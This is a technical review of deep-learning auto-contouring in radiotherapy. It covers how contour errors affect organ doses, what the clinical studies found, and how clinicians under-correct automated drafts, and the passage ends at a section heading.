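Some organs fail if any one part receives too much radiation. Damage at a single level of the spinal cord can interrupt nerve signals to everything below it, so oncologists limit the highest dose anywhere in the cord. Bauer, Weinhold and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse treatment planning using deep learning-based organs at risk in radiotherapy*, give a limit of 50 Gy for their hospital in Basel. The brainstem and the optic chiasm, where the two optic nerves cross, have limits of the same kind. For these organs, clinics often use a near-maximum dose instead, such as the dose to the hottest 1% of the organ, so that the result does not depend on a single voxel.

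Other organs keep working as long as enough of their tissue survives. A parotid gland, for example, makes saliva in many small units, and the undamaged ones keep working when others fail. The Basel clinic therefore limits the mean parotid dose to 26 Gy in general, and to 20 Gy for the gland on the side away from the tumour. Lung limits usually apply to a volume, such as the share of lung that receives 20 Gy or more.

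The following two examples are illustrative. In the first, the dose falls by 3 Gy per millimetre from the target towards the spinal cord, and the cord contour stops 2 mm short on the target side. The planner gets the maximum inside the contour down to 45 Gy. The real cord extends 2 mm further towards the target, so its maximum is

45 + 2 × 3 = 51 Gy

The real maximum dose exceeds the 50 Gy limit, but the dose-volume histogram still shows 45 Gy. If the contour missed the same 2 mm on the far side of the cord instead, the real maximum would stay at 45 Gy.

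In the second example, a parotid contour leaves out a tenth of the gland, and that tenth receives 50 Gy. The planner has brought the mean inside the contour to 26 Gy. The mean for the whole gland is

0.9 × 26 + 0.1 × 50 = 28.4 Gy

If the missing tenth received 26 Gy, the mean would not change, and if it received 10 Gy, the true mean would be 24.4 Gy, lower than planned. The Dice score is about 0.95 in all three cases.

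The error in the mean dose is the missing fraction multiplied by the difference in dose between the missing part and the rest. To raise the parotid's mean by 6 Gy, as much as the cord's maximum rose, the contour would have to miss a quarter of the gland, with that quarter receiving 50 Gy. Contour errors matter even less for large organs with volume limits. If 30% of a patient's 3,500 cm³ of lung receives 20 Gy or more, and the contour misses 50 cm³ of that tissue, the planner sees 29%.

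Very small organs such as the cochlea are an exception, because a limit on the mean dose gives them almost no protection against a misplaced contour. A sphere with the volume of a cochlea is about 5 mm across, so a contour shifted 2 mm along the same 3 Gy per millimetre gradient misstates the mean dose by the full 6 Gy.

Distance from the target matters mainly because the dose gradient tends to vary with it. Many clinics now deliver radiation in arcs, with the machine reshaping the beam as it circles the patient. This fits the high dose closely to the target, so the dose usually falls most steeply just outside it. Further away, the dose might change by only 0.2 Gy per millimetre, and a 2 mm error would then make a difference of 0.4 Gy. Distance from the target is a less reliable guide to the gradient when the beams come from a few fixed directions, because steep gradients can then lie far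 from the target.

The remaining factor is how far the planned dose is below the limit. An extra 6 Gy would put a spinal cord planned to 45 Gy over its limit, but not one planned to 30 Gy.

### Automated contours on an approved plan

In the simplest dose study, researchers lay the automated contours over the approved treatment plan and read off the dose inside them. *Cross‐anatomical evaluation of a deep‐learning auto‐contouring system* (Endo, Nakamura and colleagues, 2026) did this for 120 patients at a Japanese cancer centre, 20 from each of six body regions, using unedited contours from Fujifilm's SYNAPSE software. In 88.1% of the structures evaluated, the dose or volume figure was within 5% of the figure for the manual contour. Results varied more for the chiasm, heart and rectum. A 5% difference is not always trivial, since 5% of a 54 Gy limit is 2.7 Gy.

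The automated contours met the clinic's dose limits 93.9% of the time, and the manual ones 95.1%. Of all the breaches that Endo and colleagues found, 24.6% occurred only with the automated contour. These were false alarms, which may lead a planner to spare tissue needlessly. Another 1.7% occurred only with the manual contour. Assuming the manual contour is right, these were overdoses that a planner would miss by using the automated one.

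The method behind this result was unlikely to reveal hidden overdoses. The planners had already shaped the dose around the manual contours, so most of those contours met their limits. If the planners had worked from the automated contours instead, they could have put more dose into any tissue those contours left out. Testing whether this happens requires a new plan based on the automated contours.

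### Plans made on unedited contours

Bauer and colleagues made new plans for 25 consecutive patients with head and neck cancer. Oncologists first drew the organs by hand without seeing the contours from the Limbus software, and a dosimetrist planned the treatment as usual. The researchers then replaced the manual contours with unedited ones from Limbus and reran the optimisation with the same settings and targets. They measured the dose that each plan gave to the organs as drawn by hand.

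| Organ | Dose measure | Mean, manual contours (Gy) | Mean, automated contours (Gy) | Change in individual patients (Gy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinal cord | Maximum | 42.9 | 43.8 | −1.3 to +10.4 |
| Right parotid | Mean | 35.9 | 36.0 | −2.4 to +4.3 |
| Left parotid | Mean | 34.0 | 34.1 | −3.3 to +3.8 |
| Left submandibular gland | Mean | 49.4 | 49.8 | −0.8 to +6.5 |
| Mandible | Hottest 2% | 64.4 | 64.4 | −1.1 to +1.2 |

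The averages changed little, with target coverage falling by less than 1 Gy, and oncologists judged every plan acceptable. But in one patient the maximum dose to the spinal cord rose from 34.6 to 45.0 Gy, while the next largest rise was 3.0 Gy. The clinician had drawn that patient's cord only 1 to 2 mm wider than the software had.

Four oncologists had also rated the automated contours from 1 to 6, and even the worst-rated cord contour averaged 5.8. The contour behind the 10.4 Gy rise therefore looked close to perfect, and a reviewer who checked only its appearance would almost certainly have passed it. That might have been the right decision, because 45 Gy was within the limit and the clinician may have drawn the cord too generously, in which case the real cord received less. The contour's position alone could explain a rise this large only if the dose gradient were 5 to 10 Gy per millimetre,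 so the optimiser probably also produced a different dose distribution.

The published dose comparison leaves out the larynx and the pharyngeal constrictors, the throat muscles used in swallowing. These omissions matter because the larynx had the lowest average rating and one contour of the constrictors averaged only 1.3 out of 6. The parotids' mean doses were well above 26 Gy in both sets of plans because the clinic prioritises tumour coverage. When the target largely determines an organ's dose, a contour error can change that dose less. Limbus initially supplied the software under a research agreement, and at least one author lists a Limbus affiliation.

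*Auto-Segmentation and Auto-Planning in Automated Radiotherapy for Prostate Cancer* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared automated plans made with edited and unedited organ contours and found no significant difference in dose. Most of the drafts were already close to the manual contours. The bladder, for example, needed changes to only about 3% of its volume, so editing it could hardly have altered the plan. Finding no significant difference across a group is also weak evidence about rare cases like the one in Basel. Arjmandi and colleagues and Guberina and colleagues also measured dose, but for contours that clinicians had already reviewed.

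### How well geometric scores predict dose

Alzahrani, Henry and colleagues (2024), in *Dosimetric impact of contour editing on CT and MRI deep‐learning autosegmentation*, tested automated contours of brain organs in Leeds. They trained two models for CT and three for MRI, and laid the models' contours over the treatment plans of patients with glioma, a type of brain tumour. They tested the CT models on ten patients and the MRI models on nine. For the most critical organs, they called a change in dose clinically significant if it exceeded half the average gap between the planned dose and the dose limit.

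The optic chiasm crossed that threshold in four to seven patients, depending on the model. In four of the five models, it did so more often than any other organ. In the fifth, a CT model that sometimes put organs in entirely the wrong place, the brainstem crossed it in five patients and the chiasm in four.

In the MRI tests of patients prescribed 60 Gy, the threshold for the chiasm was only 0.5 Gy, because the average chiasm dose was already within about 1 Gy of the 54 Gy limit. The threshold for the left optic nerve was 5.2 Gy. The chiasm's poor results are therefore partly due to its dose being so close to the limit. Some of the errors were still large. With one CT model, the near-maximum dose was off by an average of 19 Gy in three patients. The chiasm is barely visible on CT, and Alzahrani and colleagues conclude that contours of it may need editing.

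The brainstem had the opposite problem, with good contours but significant changes in dose. In the MRI cases above the threshold, its contours had Dice scores of at least 0.89 and mean distances from the reference of 1 mm or less, yet the dose differed by up to 19%. The upper brainstem often lay against the target. In one patient, one model's contour error fell on a steep dose gradient and changed the dose by 4.1 Gy, while another model's error fell where the dose was nearly uniform and changed it by 0.4 Gy.

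Across the organs, Dice scores correlated only weakly with the size of the dose change, with coefficients between −0.30 and −0.40. Coefficients for the mean distance ranged from 0.11 to 0.54, and none of the correlations for either measure was statistically significant. Even a coefficient of −0.40 would mean that the Dice score accounted for only 16% of the variation in dose change. Nine or ten patients are too few to measure the relationship precisely, but the parotid example gives good reason to expect a weak one.

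Other studies found similar results, with some exceptions. Alzahrani and colleagues cite work on chest organs in which dose differences were more closely related to steep dose gradients than to geometric errors. They also cite a study of oesophageal cancer that found a significant overall correlation between Dice score and dose, though the correlation did not hold for every patient or organ.

The Japanese results include the reverse case, where contours scored poorly but probably did little harm. SYNAPSE's spinal cord contours were more than 10 mm from the manual ones on average in most regions, yet three oncologists gave them close to full marks. The distance probably reflects extra length, since Endo and colleagues deliberately did not trim the contours to the department's usual start and end slices. Extra cord well outside the beams receives little dose and does not change the maximum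 dose.

Within a single organ, geometry can be more informative about dose. *AI-Based Dose Compliance of Secondary Organs at Risk* (Costin, Marcu and Marcu, 2026) compared automated and manual contours of ten organs in 50 Romanian patients with head and neck cancer. The dose difference, manual minus automated, ranged from −4.2 Gy for the oral cavity to +4.5 Gy for the brainstem. For the oral cavity, this difference correlated strongly with the HD95 (−0.80). The negative sign suggests that the automated contours that deviated most also received more dose, perhaps because they tended to extend towards the tumour. Correlations for the other organs were moderate at best.

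Costin and colleagues measured these dose differences against an unusual reference, which included only the region where an oncologist's and a physicist's contours overlapped. This reference leaves out the disputed edges of each organ, where small disagreements can matter most.

### Organs that nobody contoured

A planner cannot apply a dose limit to an organ that has no contour. In the Romanian hospital, staff routinely outlined ten organs for head and neck patients. Costin and colleagues had the software outline 29 more, which they call secondary organs, and checked the dose to each. Of 1,500 dose values, 8.5% were over the limit.

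The pharyngeal constrictors exceeded their dose limit in 56% of patients. In half of all patients, part of this muscle lay inside the tumour volume, so planners could not have spared it completely. Tumour overlap is less likely to explain the high dose to the glottis, the part of the larynx that contains the vocal cords. Its mean dose averaged 51.5 Gy against a limit of 45 Gy, even after the researchers excluded patients with tumours there. One patient's right inner ear received a maximum of 69.8 Gy, against a limit of 50 Gy.

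Better planning might have lowered some of these doses, which is a good argument for having software contour organs that staff do not have time to draw. But nobody drew the secondary organs by hand to check the software's contours. Good results for the submandibular glands do not show that it can find an optic nerve, and a misplaced contour alone can make an organ's dose look alarmingly high. In Leeds, one model labelled a piece of brain near the target as the right lens, which raised the lens's apparent dose by 446%.

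The mean dose to the sublingual glands, under the tongue, had a modest correlation of 0.45 with dry mouth, and the correlations for swallowing problems were weak.

### The ARCHERY trial

The largest test of automated planning, the ARCHERY trial, covers the whole process. It used the Radiotherapy Planning Assistant, software from the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas that contours organs and targets and then sets the beams. *ARCHERY* (Aggarwal, Court and colleagues, 2023) sets out the plan for the trial, which ran at six public hospitals in India, Jordan, Malaysia and South Africa. Clinicians still outlined any visible tumour, but for prostate cancer the software drew the target as well.

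Every patient received the treatment local staff had planned by hand. The automated plan went to a panel of oncologists with more than ten years' experience, and two of them scored its contours independently. If they disagreed about whether the contours were acceptable, a third reviewer decided. Software checked the doses against preset limits, and reviewers judged whether any breach was justified. A plan passed only if both its contours and doses were acceptable, though they could still need minor edits.

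*AI tool for radiotherapy shows promise in global effort* (2026), a news release from King's College London, the chief investigator's university, reports that the trial recruited more than 1,000 patients. It says the software planned treatment to a high standard in over 95% of cervical cancer cases and 85% of prostate cases. The researchers presented these figures at a conference before publishing them in full. The university said in June that the head and neck results would follow later in 2026, but they do not appear to have come out by early October.

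The university calls the prostate result suitable for routine use, but the protocol set a stricter standard. It assumed a 95% success rate and aimed to show that the true rate was above 90%. With the planned 330 prostate patients, a result of 85% would give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 81% to 89%, entirely below 90%. Aggarwal and colleagues had also written that clinicians would be unlikely to accept a rate such as 80%.

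ARCHERY gives no direct evidence on how well human review works. The panel judged unedited plans for research, with at least two experts looking at each set of contours. In a clinic, one oncologist may check the same contours while tired and short of time. About one in seven prostate plans were unacceptable, and the trial does not show how many of these she would catch or whether her corrections would make them acceptable. The panel did not score the manual plans, so their failure rate is unknown. Each published figure also combines contours and doses, so it is unclear whether the failures came from targets, organs at risk or beams.

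The researchers did not collect patient outcomes, since no patient received an automated plan. The trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *Evaluation of an artificial intelligence tool to automate radiotherapy treatment* (2022), also lists exclusions for patients with earlier curative surgery or non-dental metal implants in the treated area. Like several of the accuracy studies, ARCHERY therefore left out some of the hardest cases. The entry describes clinical peer review as required before anyone uses the software's plans for treatment, so even a 95% pass rate would not by itself justify skipping the review.

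### Organs by consequence of error

The ranking below is a judgement based on how severe the injury would be, how small an error could cause it and how often the organ lies near a target. It assumes that each organ is close to the target, since a parotid beside the tumour deserves more attention than a stretch of spinal cord 10 cm away. Except for the lung measure, the dose limits are examples from the clinics described above, and other clinics use different ones.

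| Stakes | Organ | Example of a limit | Possible harm | Error most likely to matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Spinal cord | Maximum 50 Gy | Paralysis | Contour 1–2 mm short on the target side |
| High | Optic chiasm and optic nerves | 54 Gy to the hottest 1% | Loss of sight | Missing part, especially where there is little headroom |
| High | Brainstem | 54 Gy to the hottest 5% | Severe nerve damage | Small error at the upper end, beside a brain target |
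| Medium | Rectum | Less than 25% receives 65 Gy | Bleeding | Misplaced front wall, or extra bowel that dilutes the percentage |
| Medium | Pharyngeal constrictors and larynx | Mean 50 Gy and 40 Gy | Difficulty swallowing, voice changes | No contour at all, or a missing part near the target |
| Medium | Cochlea | 45 Gy to half the organ | Hearing loss | Whole contour shifted by 1–2 mm in a steep gradient |
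| Medium | Parotid glands | Mean 26 Gy | Dry mouth | Missing portion on the target side |
| Lower | Lungs | Share receiving 20 Gy or more | Lung inflammation, which can be serious | Large missing region |
| Lower | Mandible | Maximum 72 Gy | Bone death | Missing bone beside the target |
| Lower | Lens | 6 Gy to the hottest 1% | Cataract, usually treatable | Contour in the wrong place |
| Lower | Femoral heads | Mean 37 Gy | Fracture or bone death | Gross failure, for example around a metal hip |

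## Experiments on how well clinicians correct automated contours

Most dose studies test contours as the software drew them, but in a clinic somebody reviews the contours before planning starts. The harm from an error therefore depends on how much of it the reviewer removes. Researchers can measure this if they know where the contour should lie and have the same clinician correct a better and a worse draft contour on the same scan. In a German experiment that met both conditions, physicians removed less than a third of the error on average. The physicians were correcting a target volume, and the evidence on organs at risk is more mixed.

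### Three starting contours for the same bladder

Guberina and colleagues simulated online adaptive radiotherapy with 13 physicians at a university hospital in Essen. In this type of treatment, staff scan the patient at each session and adjust the plan to that day's anatomy. Bladders fill and move, so clinics that do not adapt the plan often add a margin of more than 10 mm around the target. Adaptation should allow a smaller margin if the day's contours are correct.

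Each physician saw two scans from one treatment session side by side. The earlier scan showed the approved target contour. Software had placed a version of that contour on the later scan, and the physician had to correct it until it covered the same anatomy. The software used one of three methods: the first deformed the original contour to follow changes in the bladder and rectum, the second also used image brightness, and the third copied the contour without deforming it. Over three sittings of up to 100 minutes each, every physician corrected the same ten cases from all three starting contours, in random order and without knowing the patient or the method.

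To judge the corrections, the researchers needed places where they knew the correct contour. They screened 213 treatment sessions and chose 13 small patches of target surface where the two deforming methods disagreed by more than 5 mm. Each patch lay near a landmark, such as the pubic bone or a calcification in the prostate, so the researchers could align the two scans locally and transfer the patch's true position.

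They then compared each physician's corrections of the worse and better deformed contours for each patch. Thirteen physicians and 13 patches gave 169 pairs. The contour that started out worse was still further from the truth after correction in 151 pairs (89%). If the physicians had corrected every error fully, this would have happened by chance in about half the pairs.

The physicians made the larger edit to the worse contour in 119 of the 169 pairs, but they usually did not move that contour far enough.

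Within each pair, the scan, the patch and the physician were the same and only the starting contour differed, so the difficulty of the scan cannot explain this result. However, the 169 pairs are weaker evidence than 169 independent comparisons would be, because they come from only 13 patches, and the same method was worse in 11 of them.

### How much of the error remains

Guberina and colleagues also fitted a line through the errors before and after correction, counting errors inward and outward with opposite signs. The line passes close to zero, so the relation reduces to

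residual error = slope × initial error

A slope of 0 would mean that physicians removed the whole error, and a slope of 1 that they removed none. The average slope was 0.70. If the starting contour is 10 mm out of place, the expected error after correction is

0.70 × 10 mm = 7 mm

Individual physicians' slopes ranged from 0.43 to 1.03. The physician who corrected most would leave 4.3 mm of the 10 mm error, and the one who corrected least would leave all of it. Each slope has a standard error of about 0.07, so the extremes probably overstate the true range a little. Single results also scattered around the line with a standard deviation of 2 mm, so an average physician could easily leave an error of 5 to 9 mm.

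Experience helped only moderately. Physicians with more than two years of contouring experience had slopes about 0.12 to 0.13 lower than those with less, a difference of just over 1 mm in the 10 mm case. Those with more than four years did no better than those with two to four. The spread between individuals was several times larger than the effect of experience, so a department could not pick its most reliable reviewers by seniority alone.

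The relation explains why the worse contour so often stayed worse. If one draft is off by 10 mm and another by 3 mm, average corrections reduce the errors to 7 mm and 2.1 mm, which still leaves a gap of 4.9 mm. A scatter of 2 mm would rarely reverse their order.

An average slope of 0.70 could mean that physicians removed about 30% of every error, or that they fixed three errors in ten completely and missed the other seven. In the second case, errors of 10 mm would end up as either 0 mm or 10 mm, with a standard deviation of about 4.6 mm. The observed scatter was less than half that. This favours partial correction, which anchoring would produce, though the scatter also includes smaller errors, for which the two patterns are harder to tell apart.

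Merging all 13 physicians' corrected versions of each contour with the STAPLE algorithm did not solve the problem either. The merged contours had a slope of 0.62, not clearly better than the individual average. Merging cancels errors that differ from person to person, but these physicians had all started from the same draft and corrected it too little, so they shared an error that merging could not cancel. Researchers who build a reference by asking several experts to edit one automated contour face the same problem.

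### Automation bias or reasonable caution

Guberina and colleagues attribute the remaining error to automation bias, but their results also fit a more charitable explanation. A physician who cannot see an edge clearly has two imperfect sources of information, the draft and her own reading of the scan, and it makes sense to settle somewhere between them. If the two sources err independently, the best weight for the draft is

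w = σ²(own) / (σ²(own) + σ²(draft))

where σ(own) and σ(draft) are the typical errors of her reading and of the draft. A physician who leaves 70% of an error behaves as though w were 0.70. That would be the right weight if her own reading were typically about 1.5 times as far off as the draft.

Clinicians may have been right to trust the draft that much on most of the target surface, since the two deforming methods differed by a median of only 1.8 mm outside the test patches. But the researchers chose the patches because one method had gone unusually wrong there, and clinicians who trust such a contour as much as an ordinary one will leave too much of the error in place. This helps explain the behaviour but doesn't make it safe, because the main purpose of a review is to catch unusual errors.

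The physicians gave the draft a similar weight outside the patches, where about 75% of the difference between the two methods' contours remained after editing. Nobody knew the true position there, so this figure measures only how far the edits brought the two versions together.

The experiment cannot show which explanation is correct, because no physician drew the target on the second scan from scratch. Unaided drawings would have shown how accurately the physicians could place the border, and therefore how much they should have relied on the draft.

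### What the remaining error did to the dose

The dose results concern the strip of target that lies outside the contour. Guberina and colleagues summarised the dose in each strip as an equivalent uniform dose (EUD), the even dose that should have the same effect as the actual uneven one:

EUD = (Σ vᵢ Dᵢᵃ)^(1/a)

Here vᵢ is the share of the strip that receives dose Dᵢ. The researchers set a to −20 so that the parts with the lowest dose dominate the EUD, because tumour cells that survive there can regrow. If half of a strip receives the full dose and half receives 80% of it, the mean dose is 90% but the EUD is about 83%.

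With a 3 mm margin around the uncorrected contour from the method that was usually worse, 38% of the strips had an EUD below 95%. After the physicians' corrections, the share was 23% with the same margin, 15% with a 5 mm margin and 8% with a 7 mm margin. These percentages match five, three, two and one of the 13 strips, so one strip more or less would change a percentage by about 8 points. The corrections improved the dose, but keeping the EUD at 95% or higher in more than 90% of the strips still required a 7 mm margin.

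The strips that remained after correction were small, with a median of 1.4% of the target volume. The errors will partly cancel over a course of treatment if they fall in different places from one session to the next. But they might well recur in the same place, because these patients' bladders tended to fill between the first scan and the second. Guberina and colleagues suggest that, if the results from the patches held for the whole target, the part of the margin that allows for changes in anatomy could shrink to about 70% of its usual size.

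It is uncertain how far any of this applies to organs at risk. A bladder cancer target can include part of the bladder wall and tissue outside it where the oncologist suspects spread, so often no visible edge shows where the contour belongs. All the physicians also came from one hospital. If the average slope did hold for the earlier example of a spinal cord contour that stopped 2 mm short, the reviewer would leave 1.4 mm of the error. With the same planned dose and gradient, the cord would receive

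45 + 1.4 × 3 = 49.2 Gy

This is just under the 50 Gy limit. Without the correction, the dose would be 51 Gy. A reviewer with a slope near 1 would leave the cord over the limit. The cord's border is easier to see than a bladder target's, so reviewers may correct it better.

### Closer agreement without better accuracy

The prostate study by Arjmandi and colleagues covers organs at risk as well as the target, and it includes the unaided contours that the Essen experiment lacked. Its two oncologists agreed more closely on both the prostate and the rectum when they edited drafts from the Limbus software. For the prostate, the Dice score between them rose from 0.78 to 0.89, and the HD95 fell from 15.9 mm to 4.7 mm. Each oncologist was also more consistent when repeating their own contours.

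The residual-error relation shows how agreement can improve like this without any gain in accuracy. Let b be the error in a draft that two clinicians both edit, s the share of it that each leaves in place, and e₁ and e₂ their own independent errors. Then

first clinician's error = s·b + e₁

second clinician's error = s·b + e₂

difference between them = e₁ − e₂

When two clinicians correct the same draft, any error they both leave in it doesn't affect the distance between their contours. If the draft is off by 10 mm, both clinicians leave 70% of that error, and their own errors are 1 mm in opposite directions, their contours will be 6 mm and 8 mm from the truth but only 2 mm apart. Two clinicians who drew by hand, with errors of 3 mm in opposite directions, would be 6 mm apart, though both would be more accurate.

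Darby and colleagues give the same warning, and their review shows how large the apparent gains can be. In one of the 25 studies, from 2026, four clinicians outlined the sigmoid colon, the loop of bowel above the rectum, in five patients. Their agreement rose from a Dice score of 0.52 by hand to 0.94 when they edited the same automated drafts. The software may have helped them trace a difficult loop of bowel, or they may have kept most of the draft. Darby and colleagues had some concerns about bias in 13 of the studies. In several, clinicians saw the same scans again within a month, so they may have remembered what they drew the first time.

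To measure accuracy against a separate reference, Arjmandi and colleagues asked a panel of one radiologist and two oncologists to agree on contours, then compared the drafts, the manual contours and the edited contours with the panel's. This part of the study covered 25 patients. Each cell in the table gives the mean Dice score, followed by the mean HD95 in millimetres.

| Structure | Unedited draft | First oncologist, by hand | First oncologist, edited | Second oncologist, by hand | Second oncologist, edited |
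|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate | 0.74 / 9.7 | 0.85 / 5.8 | 0.81 / 8.3 | 0.83 / 5.4 | 0.80 / 11.8 |
| Rectum | 0.75 / 8.3 | 0.84 / 4.1 | 0.81 / 6.8 | 0.86 / 2.8 | 0.86 / 5.6 |
| Bladder | 0.93 / 4.1 | 0.93 / 2.1 | 0.94 / 3.4 | 0.91 / 4.5 | 0.94 / 1.1 |

For the prostate, both oncologists were less accurate when they edited a draft than when they contoured from scratch. By Dice score, their edits closed about two thirds of the accuracy gap between the draft and their own manual contours. By HD95, the first oncologist's edits closed only about a third of the gap, and the second's edited contours were further from the panel's than the unedited draft was. They may have corrected long stretches of the outline but left the largest discrepancies in place.

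For the rectum, the first oncologist's edited contours were somewhat worse than manual ones, while the second's matched manual ones on the Dice score but not on the HD95. Results were better for the bladder. The automated draft was already about as good as a manual contour, and the second oncologist's edited contour was clearly closer to the panel's than the manual one was.

The pattern makes sense if reviewers tend to stay close to the draft, because this does harm only when the draft is worse than what they would have drawn themselves. Errors are also easier to see on the bladder because it has a clear edge. On this evidence, a clinic has more reason to worry about automated contours of the rectum than of the bladder, even though the same person reviews both.

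The study has some weaknesses. The oncologists always drew by hand first and edited two months later, so any familiarity with the patients should have favoured the edited contours, although this makes the prostate result more convincing. The consensus is less secure because Arjmandi and colleagues do not state whether the two oncologists on the panel were the same two whose work was being compared. Some of the femoral head results are also hard to reconcile, such as a mean HD95 of 0.2 mm alongside a Dice score of 0.93, since a sphere about the size of a femoral head would have a Dice score of 0.94 with an error of 1 mm all round.

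The oncologists may also have judged the drafts good enough. Arjmandi and colleagues note that an experienced clinician may notice that a border is a few millimetres off, decide that it will not affect treatment, and leave it. The researchers did not record editing times or ask the oncologists about their decisions, so they could not distinguish such a choice from automation bias. They suggest interviews after contouring, which would be easy to add to most such studies.

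### Dose in the prostate study

Arjmandi and colleagues tested whether the errors the oncologists left were harmless by comparing doses in nine patients per oncologist. They first took a plan made for the panel's contours and recorded the dose inside the other contours without changing the beams. For the target, they measured the dose received by at least 95% of its volume, including the margin. This dose was 70.0 Gy for the panel's contours in both groups of patients.

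For the first oncologist, the dose fell to 46.3 Gy inside the manual contours and 59.0 Gy inside the edited ones. For the second, it fell to 57.2 Gy and 67.4 Gy. The edited contours therefore looked better than the manual ones, although they matched the panel's less well. Arjmandi and colleagues found that this was because, in the middle of the prostate, the edited contours were too small and the manual ones too large. When the dose is read from a fixed plan, a contour that is too small can score well because it lies well inside the high-dose region, even though leaving out part of the prostate is the more dangerous kind of target error.

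The rectum showed the opposite effect. The share of the rectum receiving 65 Gy or more was 12.9% for the panel's contours and 20.7% for the first oncologist's edited ones. The increase was smaller for the second oncologist. The researchers attributed this to extra tissue at the upper end of the edited rectum contours. All values were within the clinic's limit of 25%.

They then made a new plan for each set of contours, and the differences largely disappeared. Every plan met the clinic's limits. They conclude that planners can largely compensate for geometric differences between contours, but the result does not establish this, because they appear to have measured each new plan on the contours used to make it. If a contour leaves out part of the prostate, a competent planner will cover the contour and the graph will look fine, however little dose the missing part receives. A stronger test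 would have measured every new plan on the panel's contours, much as Bauer and colleagues measured theirs on organs drawn by hand.

The hospital also treated with four broad beams from fixed directions. If a contour left out part of the target's edge, a plan that fit the dose more tightly to the contour would usually give that part less dose.

### Oncologists judging their own edited contours

A hospital in Florence tried to detect bias without a reference contour. In *Clinical validation of an automatic atlas‐based segmentation tool for male pelvis CT* (Casati, Piffer and colleagues, 2022), five experienced oncologists contoured the bladder, rectum, pelvic lymph nodes and femoral heads of six patients, twice by hand and twice by editing automated contours. The automated contours came from a library tool with 55 stored scans, which the paper calls an atlas tool.

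Editing cut the average contouring time from 35.5 to 19.5 minutes per patient. Four of the oncologists then marked a mixture of contours, including their own manual and edited ones, as acceptable or in need of correction, without knowing who had drawn each contour or how. This gave 96 pairs in which the same oncologist judged their own manual and edited contours of the same structure.

| | Manual contour accepted | Manual contour rejected |
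|---|---|---|
| Edited contour accepted | 81 | 8 |
| Edited contour rejected | 4 | 3 |

Casati and colleagues found no significant difference (p = 0.39) and report that they detected no bias. However, the test had little chance of detecting one, because only the 12 pairs with different verdicts count towards the comparison, and at least 10 of them would have had to favour the same method for the difference to reach significance.

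The main weakness is that the same oncologists edited and judged the contours, and a larger sample would not fix this. An oncologist who leaves a misplaced border because it looks plausible will probably find it plausible again a few weeks later. The test shows that the oncologists were about as satisfied with their edited contours as with their manual ones, but it would miss any error they could not see, or did not look for, on both occasions.

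The study's gains in accuracy have a similar problem. The researchers compared manual contours with a consensus of the manual contours, and edited contours with a consensus of the edited ones. If all five oncologists had left the same error in a draft, the consensus would contain it too, and their contours would still score well. Darby and colleagues include this study in their review but credit only Arjmandi and colleagues with an explicit assessment of automation bias. Casati and colleagues also attempted one, but it could not show whether the bias occurred.

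Recording what clinicians do on screen shows more directly where their attention goes. In an experiment in Toulouse, five physicians outlined brain tumours with a simple tool that fills in a slice from the contours drawn above and below it. They corrected the filled-in contours about as often as those they had started by hand (48% against 47%). But they went back to every slice they had started by hand, and never went back to 20 of the 136 slices the tool had filled in. They had looked at those 20 for an average of 0.6 seconds each.

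One physician accounted for 13 of the 20, which again suggests that individuals differ greatly. The physicians chose when to use the tool, so they may have saved it for easy slices that needed little checking. The experiment had no reference for judging whether any of the unvisited contours were wrong.

### Trainees and the contours their seniors approve

Trainees have the most to gain from a good draft contour, but they may also be the least able to spot a bad one. A randomised trial at a single American institution tested trainees during real high-dose-rate prostate brachytherapy procedures, in which doctors place a radioactive source inside the prostate through needles. ASCO AI in Oncology's *AI Auto-Segmentation Narrows the Gap Between Trainee and Attending Contours* (2026) reports the results, which Bryce Thomsen presented at the American Society for Radiation Oncology's annual meeting.

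The 16 participants were 13 residents and three fellows or junior specialists, each with experience of fewer than 20 such cases. They contoured the prostate and nearby organs on ultrasound images for 36 patients, by hand for 18 patients and by editing automated contours for the other 18. According to the trial's registry entry on MedPath, the software was a U-Net, and the needles were already in place, which makes the images harder to read. A senior oncologist who did not know which method the participant had used corrected the contours before treatment.

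Trainees with the software finished about six minutes faster, and their prostate contours were significantly closer to the approved versions. The least experienced residents gained most. This is encouraging, but the approved version was the senior oncologist's edit of the trainee's own contour, so the two were never independent. If the senior leaves a share s of the trainee's error, the trial records only the part that the senior removed:

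measured error = (1 − s) × true error

With a slope of 0.70, a trainee's 10 mm error would appear as 3 mm. This would not bias the comparison if the seniors corrected the same share of the error in both groups. But if they changed automated contours less because those looked tidier, the software would appear more accurate than it was. Hiding which method produced a contour reduces this risk but does not remove it, because the seniors could still see how smooth the contour was.

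The time saving is the more reliable of the two findings because it does not depend on the approved contours. The comparison with the approved contours probably also reflects some real improvement, since most of the residents had contoured five or fewer such cases and had plenty of room to improve. However, that comparison does not show what the residents did when the software was wrong.

An older trial, which Darby and colleagues include in their review, used a similar design for organs at risk. Residents contoured 40 head and neck patients, either by hand or by editing contours from atlas software, and senior oncologists corrected the results. The Dice score between the residents' contours and the corrected ones was 0.99 with the software and 0.95 without it for the brainstem, but 0.87 with the software and 0.92 without it for the oral cavity. The seniors left the software-assisted brainstem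 contours almost unchanged, which may mean that the contours were excellent or that the seniors looked at them only briefly.

### Separating missed errors from undercorrected ones

A reviewer may miss an error, or notice it but correct it too little. Better displays or a checklist might help reviewers notice errors. Deleting the faulty section and redrawing it might reduce undercorrection, because the old border would no longer influence the new one. None of the experiments above measured the two failures separately.

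Researchers could test how well clinicians correct automated contours by planting errors in them. They might take contours that a panel had approved, remove four slices from an oesophagus, shift a cochlea by 2 mm or draw a submandibular gland that surgeons had removed, and mix these with untouched contours. They could then record how many errors each reviewer marked, how large each correction was, and how often the reviewer changed a contour that was already right. The last measure would show under-reliance, which studies of accuracy tend to leave out.

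Studies of diagnosis suggest that clinicians could miss many errors in automated contours. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion*, reviews experiments, including one in mammography, in which readers' accuracy fell sharply when the software gave a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer, though he rates this evidence as preliminary. The size of the effect may differ for contours, because a mammogram reader mostly accepts or rejects a finding, whereas someone reviewing a contour can also partly correct it.

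A planted-error study would need many errors to estimate detection rates precisely. If a reviewer found 15 of 20, the 95% confidence interval for the true detection rate would run from about 51% to 91%, too wide to distinguish a poor reviewer from a good one. Comparing the oesophagus with the cochlea would require at least that many errors for each organ. The errors would also have to be rare enough to resemble clinical work, because a reviewer who expects a fault in every third patient will probably search harder than one who has seen 50 good contours in a row. A study lasting a few weeks also could not show whether clinicians edit less after months with the same tool.

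## Records of contour editing in routine clinical use

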